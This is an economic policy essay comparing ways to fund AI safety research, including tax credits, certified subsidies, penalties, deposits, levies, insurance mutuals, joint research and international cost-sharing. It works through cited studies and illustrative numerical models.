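Hall and Van Reenen (2000), in *How Effective Are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?*, reviewed the evidence on ordinary research tax credits and concluded that a dollar of credit leads to roughly a dollar of additional research. By that estimate, a 25 percent credit on $100 million of safety research costs the government $25 million and adds about $25 million of research. The developer would have done the other $75 million anyway, so additionality is 25 percent.

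Many such estimates rely on the research spending that companies report, so relabelled expenses can look like success. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, examined a scheme that gave companies a lower tax rate if their research spending reached a set share of sales. Many companies reported just enough to qualify, and their other administrative costs fell at that threshold. The study estimates that relabelling accounted for about 24 percent of reported research spending.

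Britain's tax authority estimated that error and fraud accounted for about 17 percent of the cost of research tax relief in 2020–21, and about 24 percent in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies.

If a quarter of the safety research a developer claimed were other work relabelled as safety, that work would be as large as the entire $25 million response in the example. Relabelling could easily be more common in AI safety than in ordinary research. A tax inspector can recognise office rent in a research budget, but even a specialist may struggle to say whether a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably is alignment or product development.

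Definitions of safety research also differ widely, even when they are made in good faith. Fox (2025) estimated in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment research. Anthropic alone now seems to use computing power worth about twice that for what it calls safety research. Rapid growth explains some of the difference, but a company that chooses its own definition can also count work that Fox would leave out.

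### A credit for spending more than last year

In March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation began pressing Republicans to include its 25 percent safety credit in that year's budget bill (Axios, *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation*, 2025). The bill became law without the credit.

The group's own example leaves some doubt about how generous the credit would be. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel imagines a developer with $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying research. The 25 percent rate applies to the whole $40 million, not only to the increase over the previous year, and yields $10 million. But Haykel treats the $10 million as tax-free income. At the US federal rate of 21 percent, that would save the developer $2.1 million, about 5 percent of the cost of the research, while an ordinary tax credit would save it the full $10 million.

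If the credit applies to all safety spending, and the condition is only that a developer spend more than the year before, a developer can easily qualify for the full credit with a tiny increase. A developer that spent $40 million last year gets nothing if it spends $40 million again, but $10 million if it spends one dollar more.

Growing companies would also pass the test without changing their plans. If a developer raises its research budget from $2 billion to $4 billion and its spending on safety research from $100 million to $101 million, it qualifies, even though safety's share of the budget falls from 5 percent to about 2.5 percent.

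Congress could pay the credit only on the increase in safety spending, but that would weaken the incentive. Suppose a developer's safety spending grows every year and it adds another $20 million this year. It earns $5 million of extra credit now, but its higher baseline reduces next year's credit by $5 million. Its only gain is getting the money a year early, which is worth about $450,000 at an interest rate of 10 percent. The credit's real value is therefore about 2 percent of the added spending, compared with a stated rate of 25 percent.

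A baseline that doesn't depend on the developer's own past spending would avoid this. For example, the government could pay only for safety research above 6 percent of a developer's total research budget. Extra safety research this year would hardly affect next year's credit, and a developer whose research budget grew would have to do more safety research to qualify. A developer already above 6 percent would get some money for research it would have done anyway, and one just below would have a strong reason to relabel other research as safety research.

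The proposal has two protections against relabelling. The duty to publish lets outsiders see what the government has paid for, and developers must maintain a public plan for managing the risks of more capable systems. In Haykel's version, the company must state in the plan what it will do if a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

Neither protection ties the money to results. A developer could publish a useless paper and keep a plan that promises very little, although publication would have to meet standards that the tax authorities set. Companies could also redact sensitive findings, which is sensible for security research but prevents outsiders from fully checking some of the claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let the credit expire after ten years so that Congress reviews its effectiveness, but ten years is a long time to wait for a review in AI.

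A developer that makes a loss owes no income tax, so an ordinary tax credit gives it nothing that year. Haykel suggests the government could pay such developers in cash or let them sell the credit to a profitable company. Without either option, the credit would mainly help profitable companies, which need the money least.

### Credits for buyers

An early draft of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's tax scheme, summarized in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), combined a credit for safety research, a credit for buyers, and penalties on unsafe developers that would fund public research. According to its summary, the 2026 article keeps the two credits but funds the public research by taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers.

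Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, says the research credit would cover spending that the tax authorities can verify, including staff training, alignment research, methods for understanding models, and tests against deliberate attacks. The government would start with broad categories and refine them as the field matures. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research.

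One model for publicly funding safety research is the US tax credit for "orphan" drugs, which treat rare diseases. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) points out that drug companies already had money, but the credit changed where they spent the next dollar, and hundreds of orphan drugs won approval in the following decades. The comparison is encouraging, but the same law also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the success can't all be attributed to the credit.

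Arbel responds to the worry about relabelling by arguing that developers already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational to risk their reputation on an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy. This is a reasonable reply to the fear that safety money will pay for new capability research, but it is less convincing against ordinary relabelling. An accountant only has to put an existing project in a different category, as the Chinese companies did to save tax.

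The credit for buyers would reward safety without anyone having to examine research budgets. Arbel's example is a 10 percent tax credit on text that a business buys from an AI system certified as safe. The certificate would cover properties that buyers can't easily judge, such as how well the model withstands attacks and avoids deceptive behaviour.

Suppose a developer sells $20 billion of AI services a year and would have to spend $500 million to earn the certificate. The credit is worth $2 billion to its customers. If the developer can raise prices enough to keep half of that, it gains $1 billion, twice the cost of earning the certificate, and will seek it. A certified product would also win customers from uncertified rivals, so the incentive is strong.

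The credit costs the government $2 billion a year for $500 million of safety work, and the cost grows with sales. If the test is easy, every developer passes and the credit becomes a general subsidy for using AI. Larger sales also increase the reward for leading the market, which could intensify a race between developers. A developer that already meets the standard benefits without doing anything more, and the credit doesn't cover a dangerous model that its developer uses only internally.

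### Taking money back after an accident

Recapture ties public money to how safe a system proves to be in use. According to Narotzki, a developer would have to repay tax benefits if its AI later caused a significant safety failure. It could also owe a surcharge for deploying a system that caused foreseeable harm, for example to critical infrastructure.

Recapture alone gives developers only a weak financial incentive to prevent failures. If a developer has received $100 million in credits and expects a 5 percent chance of a failure that would force it to repay them, its expected loss is $5 million. A developer that received no credits has nothing to repay. Recapture also gives developers a reason to hide accidents, so the law must separately require them to report incidents. And if recaptured money is the only funding for public research, that research can't start until after the first failure.

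*AI Cap-and-Trade* suggests a refundable deposit instead. A company would pay the government before developing a model and get the money back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set period. With a $2 billion deposit, research that lowered the chance of such a problem from 10 to 5 percent would be worth $100 million to the developer. Because the government would already hold the money, a company couldn't avoid the loss by going bankrupt.

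Under both designs, firms gain nothing by relabelling research, because what they pay depends on whether an accident happens. The weakness is that accidents are rare. If careful developers have a 1 percent chance of an accident and careless ones have a 5 percent chance, 95 percent of the careless ones still get their deposits back. The amount at stake therefore has to be large enough to influence developers that will probably never pay. A low accident rate is also weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, and no deposit would compensate for one.

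### Paying for a level of safety

A government could also pay before any accident, based on how safe an independent auditor expects a developer to be. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* summarises work by Jensen, Trager and Emery-Xu on three policies in their race model:

- **Safety discount:** developers pay less for the inputs to safety research, but not for capability research.
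- **Certified subsidy:** an auditor examines each developer's spending plans. Developers that will reach a required level of safety get a subsidy on all their spending.
- **Penalty:** the auditor does the same, but there is no subsidy, and developers that miss the required level pay.

The summary concludes that certified subsidies and penalties can achieve much more safety than safety discounts, both in total and relative to their cost. The next table applies the equations of Jensen and colleagues to the earlier example of two identical developers, each with a 90 percent chance of not causing a disaster. To earn the certificate or avoid the penalty, a developer has to raise that chance to 95 percent. The compute columns show changes from the race without a policy.

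| Policy for both developers | Performance compute | Safety compute | Chance of disaster | Cost to the government, relative to the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no change | no change | 19.0% | 0 |
| 50% off safety compute | +15% | +79% | 16.7% | 4% |
| 95% off safety compute | +62% | 11 times as much | 9.9% | 52% |
| 30% off all compute if certified | −25% | +150% | 9.8% | 6% |
| Penalty of 2.5% of the prize | −39% | +66% | 9.8% | 0 |

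To make a disaster about half as likely, the government would have to pay nearly all the cost of safety compute, a sum equal to more than half the prize. The certified subsidy achieves the same reduction for 6 percent of the prize. The penalty costs the government only the audits, because both developers meet the standard.

The difference comes from how developers use their performance compute. A safety discount makes safety cheaper at any level of capability, so developers build more capable systems and lose some of the safety they gained. A certified developer can't make that trade because it must keep its certificate, and in this example, more capable systems need more safety compute to stay certified. Certified developers therefore slow down and also do more safety research.

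A certified subsidy also avoids the risk that a favoured developer that looks safe today could use a general discount to race harder and become less safe. The certificate depends on how safe the developer will be after receiving the money, and every developer can try to earn it.

Both developers are better off with either policy than without one. Each expects 0.31 of the prize in the original race and 0.37 when both meet the standard. But they don't meet it voluntarily, because when one does, the other can gain about 2 percent of the prize by dropping to a lower level of safety. A penalty of 2.5 percent is just large enough to outweigh that gain. According to the summary, developers may even prefer a harsher penalty if it is needed to hold their competitors to the standard.

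These results come from one set of invented numbers, and the percentages, though small, could amount to large sums. If leading the market were worth $1 trillion, the certified subsidy would cost $60 billion and the penalty would be $25 billion.

### When the standard is too low

The two policies perform very differently if the government sets the standard too low. If it requires only the 90 percent that both developers already achieve, the penalty changes nothing and costs nothing. The 30 percent discount also leaves the chance of a disaster at 19 percent, but it costs the government about 6 percent of the prize. With an even lower standard, the certified subsidy becomes a general discount on compute and raises the chance of a disaster to about 20 percent.

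A similar problem is that the government would pay developers that would qualify anyway. A developer that already meets a strict standard gets 30 percent off everything it spends, including capability research, whereas a penalty gives it no money. The government could pay only for improvement over a developer's own past safety, but that would reward developers for having been careless.

The model assumes that the auditor can tell whether a developer meets the standard. If an audit catches only half of the developers that fall short, the penalty has to be twice as large to deter them. If the auditor approves spending plans, a developer can again relabel capability work as safety work in its plan.

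No auditor can measure a 95 percent chance of avoiding disaster, so certificates would depend on tests. Arbel notes that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable. A government that used those tests might reward a developer for a more powerful model that was no safer. A good certificate would need tests on which a more capable model doesn't automatically do better, and auditors would have to change them often enough to keep developers from training models to pass them.

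The auditor also needs a reason to be strict. Bova and colleagues propose a pay scheme for regulators that would help, but it requires a second body to watch the companies too, because otherwise the government would never learn what the regulator missed.

A penalty seems the better policy if the government trusts its tests and can make the penalty large enough. But if a test wrongly fails safe systems, a penalty would impose large charges on careful companies, while a certified subsidy would only deny them a discount. When tests are poor, a modest subsidy for specific safety work may do less damage than either of those policies.

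### Rewards for methods that others use

A government can reward a developer for the safety methods it invents, which avoids having to judge the developer as a whole. Arbel suggests that patents could require developers to license these methods to competitors on fair terms for a modest royalty. The inventor would earn more as more developers used its method.

If rivals pay a royalty to use a developer's safety method, the developer's reward depends on how useful the method is rather than how much it spent. The developer also gains nothing by relabelling a method as safety work if rivals won't adopt it. But a royalty discourages some rivals from using the method, and it is hard to detect which methods a company uses in training. The government could pay the royalty itself to keep the method free for rivals, but it would still have to exclude methods that they adopt mainly because they make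 models more capable.

Governments can also reward developers with contracts and prestige. Arbel proposes giving companies that lead on safety priority in federal purchasing, and awarding a presidential medal to perhaps three organisations a year. He cites a US award for quality management that carries no cash prize but whose benefits were estimated at about 820 times its costs. He also cites a workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages.

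These figures probably overstate the effect of recognition. Companies with good safety records are more likely to join a programme that honours them, so some of the difference in injuries would exist without it. Medals cost little enough to be worth trying, but a developer competing for hundreds of billions of dollars won't slow down much to win one.

### Researchers outside the developers

Grants to universities, non-profits and independent teams avoid several of these problems. A university team usually has no large safety budget that public money could replace. It also isn't racing to build the most advanced model, so a grant doesn't free up its own money for that. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund explicitly requires additionality, meaning that the research would not happen without the money. A small academic team can make that case more credibly than a developer with billions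 of dollars to spend.

Grants also let a panel judge the quality of an idea, which tax credits don't. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* lists five questions for the Alignment Project: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it. An expert from the Institute helps shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, but a separate panel assesses them. Because specialists read the plan before it is funded, it is harder to relabel other work as safety research.

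Outside funding suits exploratory research particularly well. Trout describes a disagreement about whether small improvements to current safety methods will be enough or whether developers need a fundamentally different way to build AI. He expects spillovers to leave exploratory research in short supply. A mathematician working on a new approach may not need access to any company's latest model.

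Access to leading models matters a great deal for much safety research, because a method may work on a small public model and fail on a more capable one. Outside researchers usually can't inspect a leading model's internal workings, change its training, or study it before release. They may also lack the computing power to repeat an experiment at a realistic scale. The Alignment Project can provide more computing power than academics usually have, but its entire first funding round would pay for less than three weeks of the computing power Anthropic seems to use for safety research.

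Developers already give some outsiders money and access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million that leading developers and philanthropies set up in 2023. The UK AI Security Institute says its staff have priority access to top models, and OpenAI has agreed to let several outside evaluators examine its systems. But researchers who depend on a developer for access may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass it, and a developer can end a voluntary arrangement.

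A public grant could pay for the research and require the developer to provide access. For example, the government might give a university team $5 million in cash and give a developer a tax credit for lending the team $20 million worth of computing power and letting it study an unreleased model. The team could confirm that it had received the computing power and access, which would make relabelling much harder than in the developer's own laboratory. An independent panel should choose the team so that the developer can't pick only friendly researchers.

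This arrangement also has drawbacks. More people would see an unreleased model, which increases the risk of theft, and the developer might have to take the chips from its own safety researchers. Outside research also does not make a developer use the results, so the government might still need a safety standard or a penalty.

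## Who should pay for the research?

Taxpayers, developers or the developers' customers can pay for safety research. The law determines who is billed, but not who ends up paying. If a government charges developers $1 for each subscription and they raise the price by 60 cents, customers bear 60 percent of the charge. If it charges each developer a fixed yearly sum instead, an extra subscription costs no more to supply than before, so prices should barely change and shareholders pay.

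Taxpayers have a reason to contribute because an accident could hurt people who never use AI, but each dollar they provide costs the economy more than a dollar. Developers create the danger, and a charge on their capability research can also slow them down. The case for charging customers is weaker because a charge on sales discourages ordinary use, most of which harms nobody.

Who should pay also depends on the kind of research. A developer should pay to test its own models, much as a drug company pays for its own trials. The case for public funding is stronger for an alignment method that every developer can use, because its inventor collects so little of the benefit.

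### How much is it worth spending?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) treats the danger as a one-time risk that everyone dies at the end of a roughly ten-year period. People can consume their income or spend part of it to lower the risk. They should keep spending until the extra life expectancy that another dollar buys is worth no more than the consumption they give up.

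US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of average income. Jones assumes that the risk is 1 percent without any spending, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

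Halving the initial risk lowers the best amount to spend to 8.3 percent of GDP, while counting the welfare of one future generation raises it to 29.5 percent. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in about a third, where the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), in an article on the research for Stanford's business school, reports that 1 percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. That is about 17 times what Anthropic spends on computing power.

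The baseline answer seems inconsistent with the value of life used to calculate it. Spending 15.8 percent of average income for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. The equation seems to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of only one.

If the equation counted all ten years, the best amount in the baseline would be zero, and would stay there unless the risk exceeded about 2.4 percent. With a 5 percent risk, the lower end of AI researchers' median estimates, the best amount would be about 8 percent of GDP. With a 1 percent risk and one future generation included, it would be about 5 percent of GDP. The case for spending on this scale therefore requires a higher risk or more effective research than Jones assumes, or concern for future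 people.

Effectiveness is the hardest of these to judge. For 340 million Americans, lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth $340 billion, so a $10 billion programme would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.0003 points. Jones's baseline implies that $10 billion would achieve only a third of that. But the baseline assumes spending in the trillions, and the first few billion may well reduce the risk by much more per dollar.

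Spending in this model can also take forms other than research. Jones compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly through lost economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Slower AI development would likewise count as spending if people gave up income for it. The model can't be used to determine who should bear the cost, because it has only one representative person.

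### Taking chips from customers or from capability research

A developer that is short of chips has to take the computing power for extra safety research from its customers or from its capability research, no matter who pays for the work. Gan's paper on compute allocation compares these two sources for a single developer. In the comparison, a regulator wants the lowest possible probability of catastrophe, provided customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during takeoff, or about two months' worth.

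If customers give up all the extra compute, their share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent and the share for safety research rises from 5 to 14.8 percent. The modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

Better timing lowers it to 51 percent while customers lose the same amount. The developer starts by using more than a third of its compute for safety research, then returns to 5 percent halfway through the growth in capability. Early safety research protects against almost all the danger, and customers lose little at that stage because the models are still weak and there are few chips.

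Taking a percentage point of compute for safety research from capability research reduces danger by 25 percent more than taking it from customers, because slower capability research gives safety knowledge longer to build up. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the chips that capability research no longer needs once takeoff is over. How much they lose by waiting for the chips depends on how many of those chips can serve customers.

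| Source of extra safety compute | Danger removed per unit of lost service if customers get 95% of compute after takeoff | If they get 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Capability research | 0.062 | 0.111 |

Taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research are equally good if customers get 63.5 percent of compute after takeoff. Above that share it is better to take compute from customers, and below it from capability research. In the model, the value of services grows with the square root of compute, so raising customers' share from 35.2 to 63.5 percent makes services √(63.5/35.2) − 1, or 34 percent, more valuable. If customers gain more than that when takeoff ends, delaying the end harms them more than giving up some compute would.

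The threshold moves a long way when some assumptions change.

| Assumption changed | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute, not 50% | 97.4% |
| Three quarters of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, not half | 75.2% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services, not 11.5% | 106.5% |
| Extra compute loses its value to customers faster (exponent 0.25, not 0.5) | 239.9% |
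| Extra compute loses its value to customers more slowly (exponent 0.75) | 42.9% |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months, not 18 | 60.9% |

Customers can get at most 95 percent of compute after takeoff, because safety research keeps 5 percent. If the threshold is above 95 percent, taking compute from capability research always sacrifices less than taking it from customers. The probability of catastrophe at full speed doesn't affect the threshold. If that probability is 25 percent instead of 75, taking compute from customers for safety research at the right time lowers it to 14 percent.

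Capability research is the cheaper source of compute in every case once it starts with more than about 64 percent of the total. At least 62 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than paying customers in 2025, and at least 73 percent did in the first half of 2026. The newer figure suggests that some chips should come from capability research, but that figure also includes free users, safety work and internal use.

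In the baseline, the source of funding makes little difference. Well-timed customer funding comes within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tests that also cuts capability research. But if capability research starts with 65 percent of compute and customers can't use the chips it later frees, also cutting that research lowers the probability of catastrophe by another 8.5 points.

A law that set only a minimum share of compute for safety research would let the developer choose where that compute comes from. In Gan's race model, the developer takes it from customers. A regulator that wanted some of it to come from capability research would have to limit that research directly.

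The allocation model contains no prices, so customers bear the burden through worse service. A subsidy could replace the developer's lost revenue at taxpayers' expense, but customers would still have fewer chips. The model also has only one developer and assumes that the regulator can enforce the split.

### Changing behaviour or raising revenue

A single levy rate can rarely both correct harm and raise revenue well, because the right corrective rate depends on the harm, while a levy meant to raise revenue should collect the required sum and change behaviour as little as possible.

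Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers do 100 units of capability research without a levy, and 5 fewer units for every $1 million the levy charges per unit.

| Levy per unit | Units of research | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 80 | $320 million |
| $10 million | 50 | $500 million |
| $16 million | 20 | $320 million |
| $20 million | 0 | 0 |

If each unit does $16 million of harm, the levy should be $16 million per unit, even though a levy of $10 million would raise more money because it would apply to more units. If each unit does only $4 million of harm, a levy of $10 million is too high. Safety researchers whose budget depended on the levy would prefer $10 million in both cases.

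The right research budget depends on what more research would achieve, which has no fixed relation to how much a levy collects. An earmarked levy, whose revenue the law reserves for one purpose, therefore ties the budget to the wrong quantity. Earmarking does make it harder for a later government to divert the money. Fixing the research budget for several years, with general taxes covering any shortfall in the levy, would be safer.

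Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, and use the revenue for safety research. The answer depends on whether the tax is meant to fund research or to slow AI development. If chip sales were $400 billion a year (an illustrative figure), a 2 percent tax would raise about $8 billion and hardly slow developers. That is ten times the value of the computing power Anthropic seems to use for safety research in a year. Raising 1 percent of US GDP would require a rate of nearly 80 percent even if chip sales didn't fall, and a tax that high would reduce them.

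The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on every barrel of oil. Careful and careless companies pay the same rate, so the tax gives them no reason to prevent spills. Trout counts such funds among the worst forms of insurance for encouraging care and considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation. A flat GPU tax would likewise give AI companies no reason to be more careful.

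Timing is another problem. In Gan's best schedule, safety research needs a large share of compute at the start, while a levy at a constant rate raises most of its money later, when the industry is larger. A government could borrow for the early research and repay the loan from the levy.

### A fee on cooperation between developers

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a levy that developers would choose to pay. A broker would help them share computing power, data and technical discoveries, charge a fee for each deal, and spend the fees on alignment research. Developers would use the broker if its fee was less than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves. If they later avoided the fee by dealing directly, the broker would exclude them from future deals.

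The fee has to be large enough to cover the harm from cooperation, which brings powerful systems closer and leaves less time for safety research. Kapelko sets it at

fee = λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ

Here D is the damage from an unsafe system, λ is the rate at which safety research makes progress, and τ is the number of years of safety research before release. The chance that the system is safe is 1 − e^(−λτ), and this chance falls by roughly λe^(−λτ) if release comes a year sooner. The deal multiplies the developers' value by k, and their value otherwise grows at rate μ, so the time saved is approximately 2(k − 1)/μ.

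If a deal makes two developers worth $500 billion each 1 percent more valuable, they gain $10 billion in total. If their value grows by 50 percent a year, the deal saves them about two weeks. With λ at 0.2, three years of safety research and possible damage of $1 trillion, the fee is $4.4 billion, which they can afford. If the possible damage is $10 trillion, the fee is $44 billion and they abandon the deal. The fee then serves its corrective purpose by stopping the deal, but the broker has no money for research.

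Successful research also reduces the fee. If research raises λ to 1, the system has a 95 percent chance of being safe and the fee should fall to $2 billion. Kapelko suggests keeping the fee fixed for each project so that research funding doesn't run out. The fee would then be partly a corrective charge and partly a way to raise revenue, which seems sensible if the danger is uncertain.

The scheme fails if too much of the funded work also makes models more capable. Let ρ be the degree of overlap, from 0 for work that improves only safety to 1 for work that improves only capabilities. Every dollar then helps both sides of a race between safety and capability. The scheme can work only if ρ is below

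ρ_crit = τΓα / (τΓα + L\*κ)

where α is how much a dollar of pure safety work speeds up safety, κ is how much a dollar of capability work speeds up capabilities, Γ is how far developers are from release, and L\* is how much safety progress they still need. If τΓα is three times L\*κ, the limit is 75 percent. Below the limit, enough deals let safety win the race. At or above it, no number of deals does, because the extra money speeds up capabilities too much.

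That result uses a simplified measure of safety. When Kapelko accounts for safety knowledge building up over time, making a very large number of deals becomes harmful if there is any overlap at all, because more money then shortens the wait for dangerous capabilities more than the wait for safety.

Kapelko would therefore fund only projects whose results correlate weakly with models' general performance on capability tests. This is more precise than asking developers to label their own work, but it would exclude some useful safety research. The larger problem is that the broker speeds up AI in order to charge for it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the damage, and if the broker underestimates it and sets the fee too low, the public could be better off without the broker.

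### Compulsory insurance as a research fund

Developers could also pay for research through insurance. Trout proposes that the few most advanced developers carry at least about $2 billion of cover for catastrophic accidents, including attacks on critical infrastructure and the misuse of AI to make weapons. They couldn't use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Trout would prefer a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders.

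The mutual would in effect be a compulsory joint research body. Spillovers would matter less to it than to a single developer, because it saves money whenever any of its members has fewer accidents. Studies that Trout cites find that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. An insurer with competitors may pay for prevention and then lose the safer customer to a rival offering a lower premium.

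The closest precedent is American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, does research and spreads good practice. They also formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. A plant owner must join the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the institute's inspections affect the premium.

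Insurance alone didn't produce this result, since plant owners already had liability cover from an investor-owned insurer when the accident happened. Federal regulators can also take away a plant's licence, which gives the institute's recommendations more force than peer pressure alone would.

The sums for AI research might be small. Insurers told Trout they would charge perhaps 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. If five developers paid $150 million each and the mutual could spare a tenth of that for research, it would have $75 million, less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone seems to spend on computing power for safety. A mutual should charge less than an ordinary insurer, which helps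 its members but leaves even less for research.

The mutual would also favour research that reduces its own claims. Trout expects it to support tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for controlling untrustworthy AI agents, but not speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to its members' current products. It would have no financial incentive to prevent losses above its maximum payout, because a $2 trillion accident would cost it no more than a $2 billion one.

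Liability law can even give a monopoly insurer a reason to avoid research. If courts hold a developer responsible only when it falls below industry standards, a better safety method raises the standard and exposes every developer the insurer covers to new claims. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

### Research that developers do together

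If five developers would each spend $100 million on similar tests, one joint project could save them up to $400 million. They would still have to decide how to divide the cost, and none of them could use the resulting method to win customers from the others, because they would all receive it on the same day.

Felstead lists several kinds of cooperation among AI firms, including testing each other's models, reporting incidents, sharing computing power and agreeing to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models in a pilot alignment evaluation, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information, though few details are public.

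Competition law could apply to these projects in different ways. A company that shares a test for deception reveals little to rivals about prices. Sharing computing power could reveal how much capacity each company has, and an agreement to pause could look like competitors restricting output together. Until 2024, US antitrust agencies had joint guidelines that recognised the benefits of some collaboration between competitors. That year, Anthropic asked for guidance on what AI developers may do together for safety.

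Felstead suggests new guidance and laws modelled on existing US rules for joint research and information sharing. Trout thinks a compulsory, government-approved mutual could also shield cooperation on safety from antitrust action. Either route could protect joint tests, incident reports and shared safety methods while firms still compete on price and for customers.

Agreements to pause or slow development are difficult because they resemble cartels more than other agreements do, even though they would keep developers from using safety gains to race faster. A government could reduce this concern by setting the limit itself, so that developers share research but don't negotiate how much each will produce.

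## What changes when some competitors are abroad?

A government can limit or charge the developers within its reach, but it has little power over their foreign rivals. The United States can tax data centres in Texas and the AI services that a Chinese developer sells to Americans, but not the research that the developer does in China, and research is the dangerous activity in the race models. A safety subsidy doesn't require power over foreign companies, and they can use the results if the researchers publish them.

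### How a levy can move activity abroad

A developer could avoid a levy on domestic data centres by renting computing power in another country. Chinese companies already do this to get around US limits on chip sales. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a new US rule is mainly meant to stop them from renting large amounts of American computing power in third countries.

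The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world and depends on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A levy could use the same test to charge an American developer for all its computing power, wherever the chips are. To avoid the levy, the developer would then have to move its headquarters, which is much harder than renting chips in Malaysia.

Business can also shift abroad without any company moving. Suppose that in the earlier two-developer example, A is at home and B is abroad, and each country suffers half the harm from capability work, wherever the work is done. If the home country charges A a levy of 3 per unit, A's work falls from 10 to 6 units, but B's rises from 10 to 12, which offsets half of A's reduction.

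| | Home country's welfare | Foreign country's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Home country charges A 3 per unit | −9 | 27 | 18 |
| Both countries charge 7.5 per unit | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The home country's levy raises the two countries' combined welfare, but the home country loses because B takes some of A's business. The home country would lose 4 even if all the harm fell at home. Both countries gain from matching levies. But governments then face the same temptation as racing developers, because either country could raise its own welfare from 25 to 75 by dropping its levy, which would leave the other at −37.5.

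The example may exaggerate the shift. In Gan's race, when one developer holds back, its rivals slow down a little too. Foreign developers also can't take much business if their models are far behind, so an American levy would work much better with a wide American lead than with a narrow one.

### Safety research that every country can use

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (University of Oxford, 2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues ask whether AI safety is a global public good, like a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can keep others from benefiting. Published safety knowledge largely fits that description, but the chips and researchers needed to produce it do not.

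*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that governments should publish alignment methods even when a hostile country will use them. If the United States keeps a better test for deception secret, its rivals will go on building less safe systems, and an accident in one could harm Americans too. Publishing the test would give up very little, since the test doesn't help anyone train a larger model.

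This argument is persuasive for tests and monitoring tools but weaker for methods that also improve the product, such as training on human feedback. The post acknowledges such methods and suggests removing the details that would help capability research, or accepting a small loss when that isn't possible. A foreign developer must also choose to use the method, and in Gan's model it would use part of the extra safety to go faster.

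Publishing safety research creates a funding problem for governments like the one it creates for firms. In the earlier subsidy example, each unit of A's safety research is worth 2 to A, 1 to B and 5 to the public. If B and half the public are abroad, the home country gets 4.5 of the total benefit of 8. The table shows the change in welfare relative to no subsidy, excluding the cost of public funds.

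| Subsidy for A's safety research | Units of research | Home country | Foreign country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56%, the best rate for the home country | 4.5 | +3.1 | +8.8 |
| 75%, and the home country pays | 8 | −3 | +21 |
| 75%, and the countries share the cost equally | 8 | +9 | +9 |

A home country acting alone funds too little safety research, and most of the benefit goes abroad. It still gains from that funding, whereas charging only A, its own developer, leaves it worse off. A government that can't get others to cooperate therefore has a stronger reason to subsidise safety research than to tax its own developers.

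### Leading and following countries

Blomquist and colleagues use the term "privileged group" for states with enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good even if nobody else contributes. The home country in the example qualifies, but a country with no developer and a tenth of the public benefit does not, because another unit of research would be worth 0.5 to it and cost at least 2. That country would pay nothing and use what others publish.

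Countries should not all contribute equally, because a few create most of the danger. The Oxford paper warns that talk of a global public good can dilute those countries' responsibility. Poorer countries may also fear that safety rules will keep them from using AI to develop. Climate negotiators answered the same objection with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties but richer ones do more.

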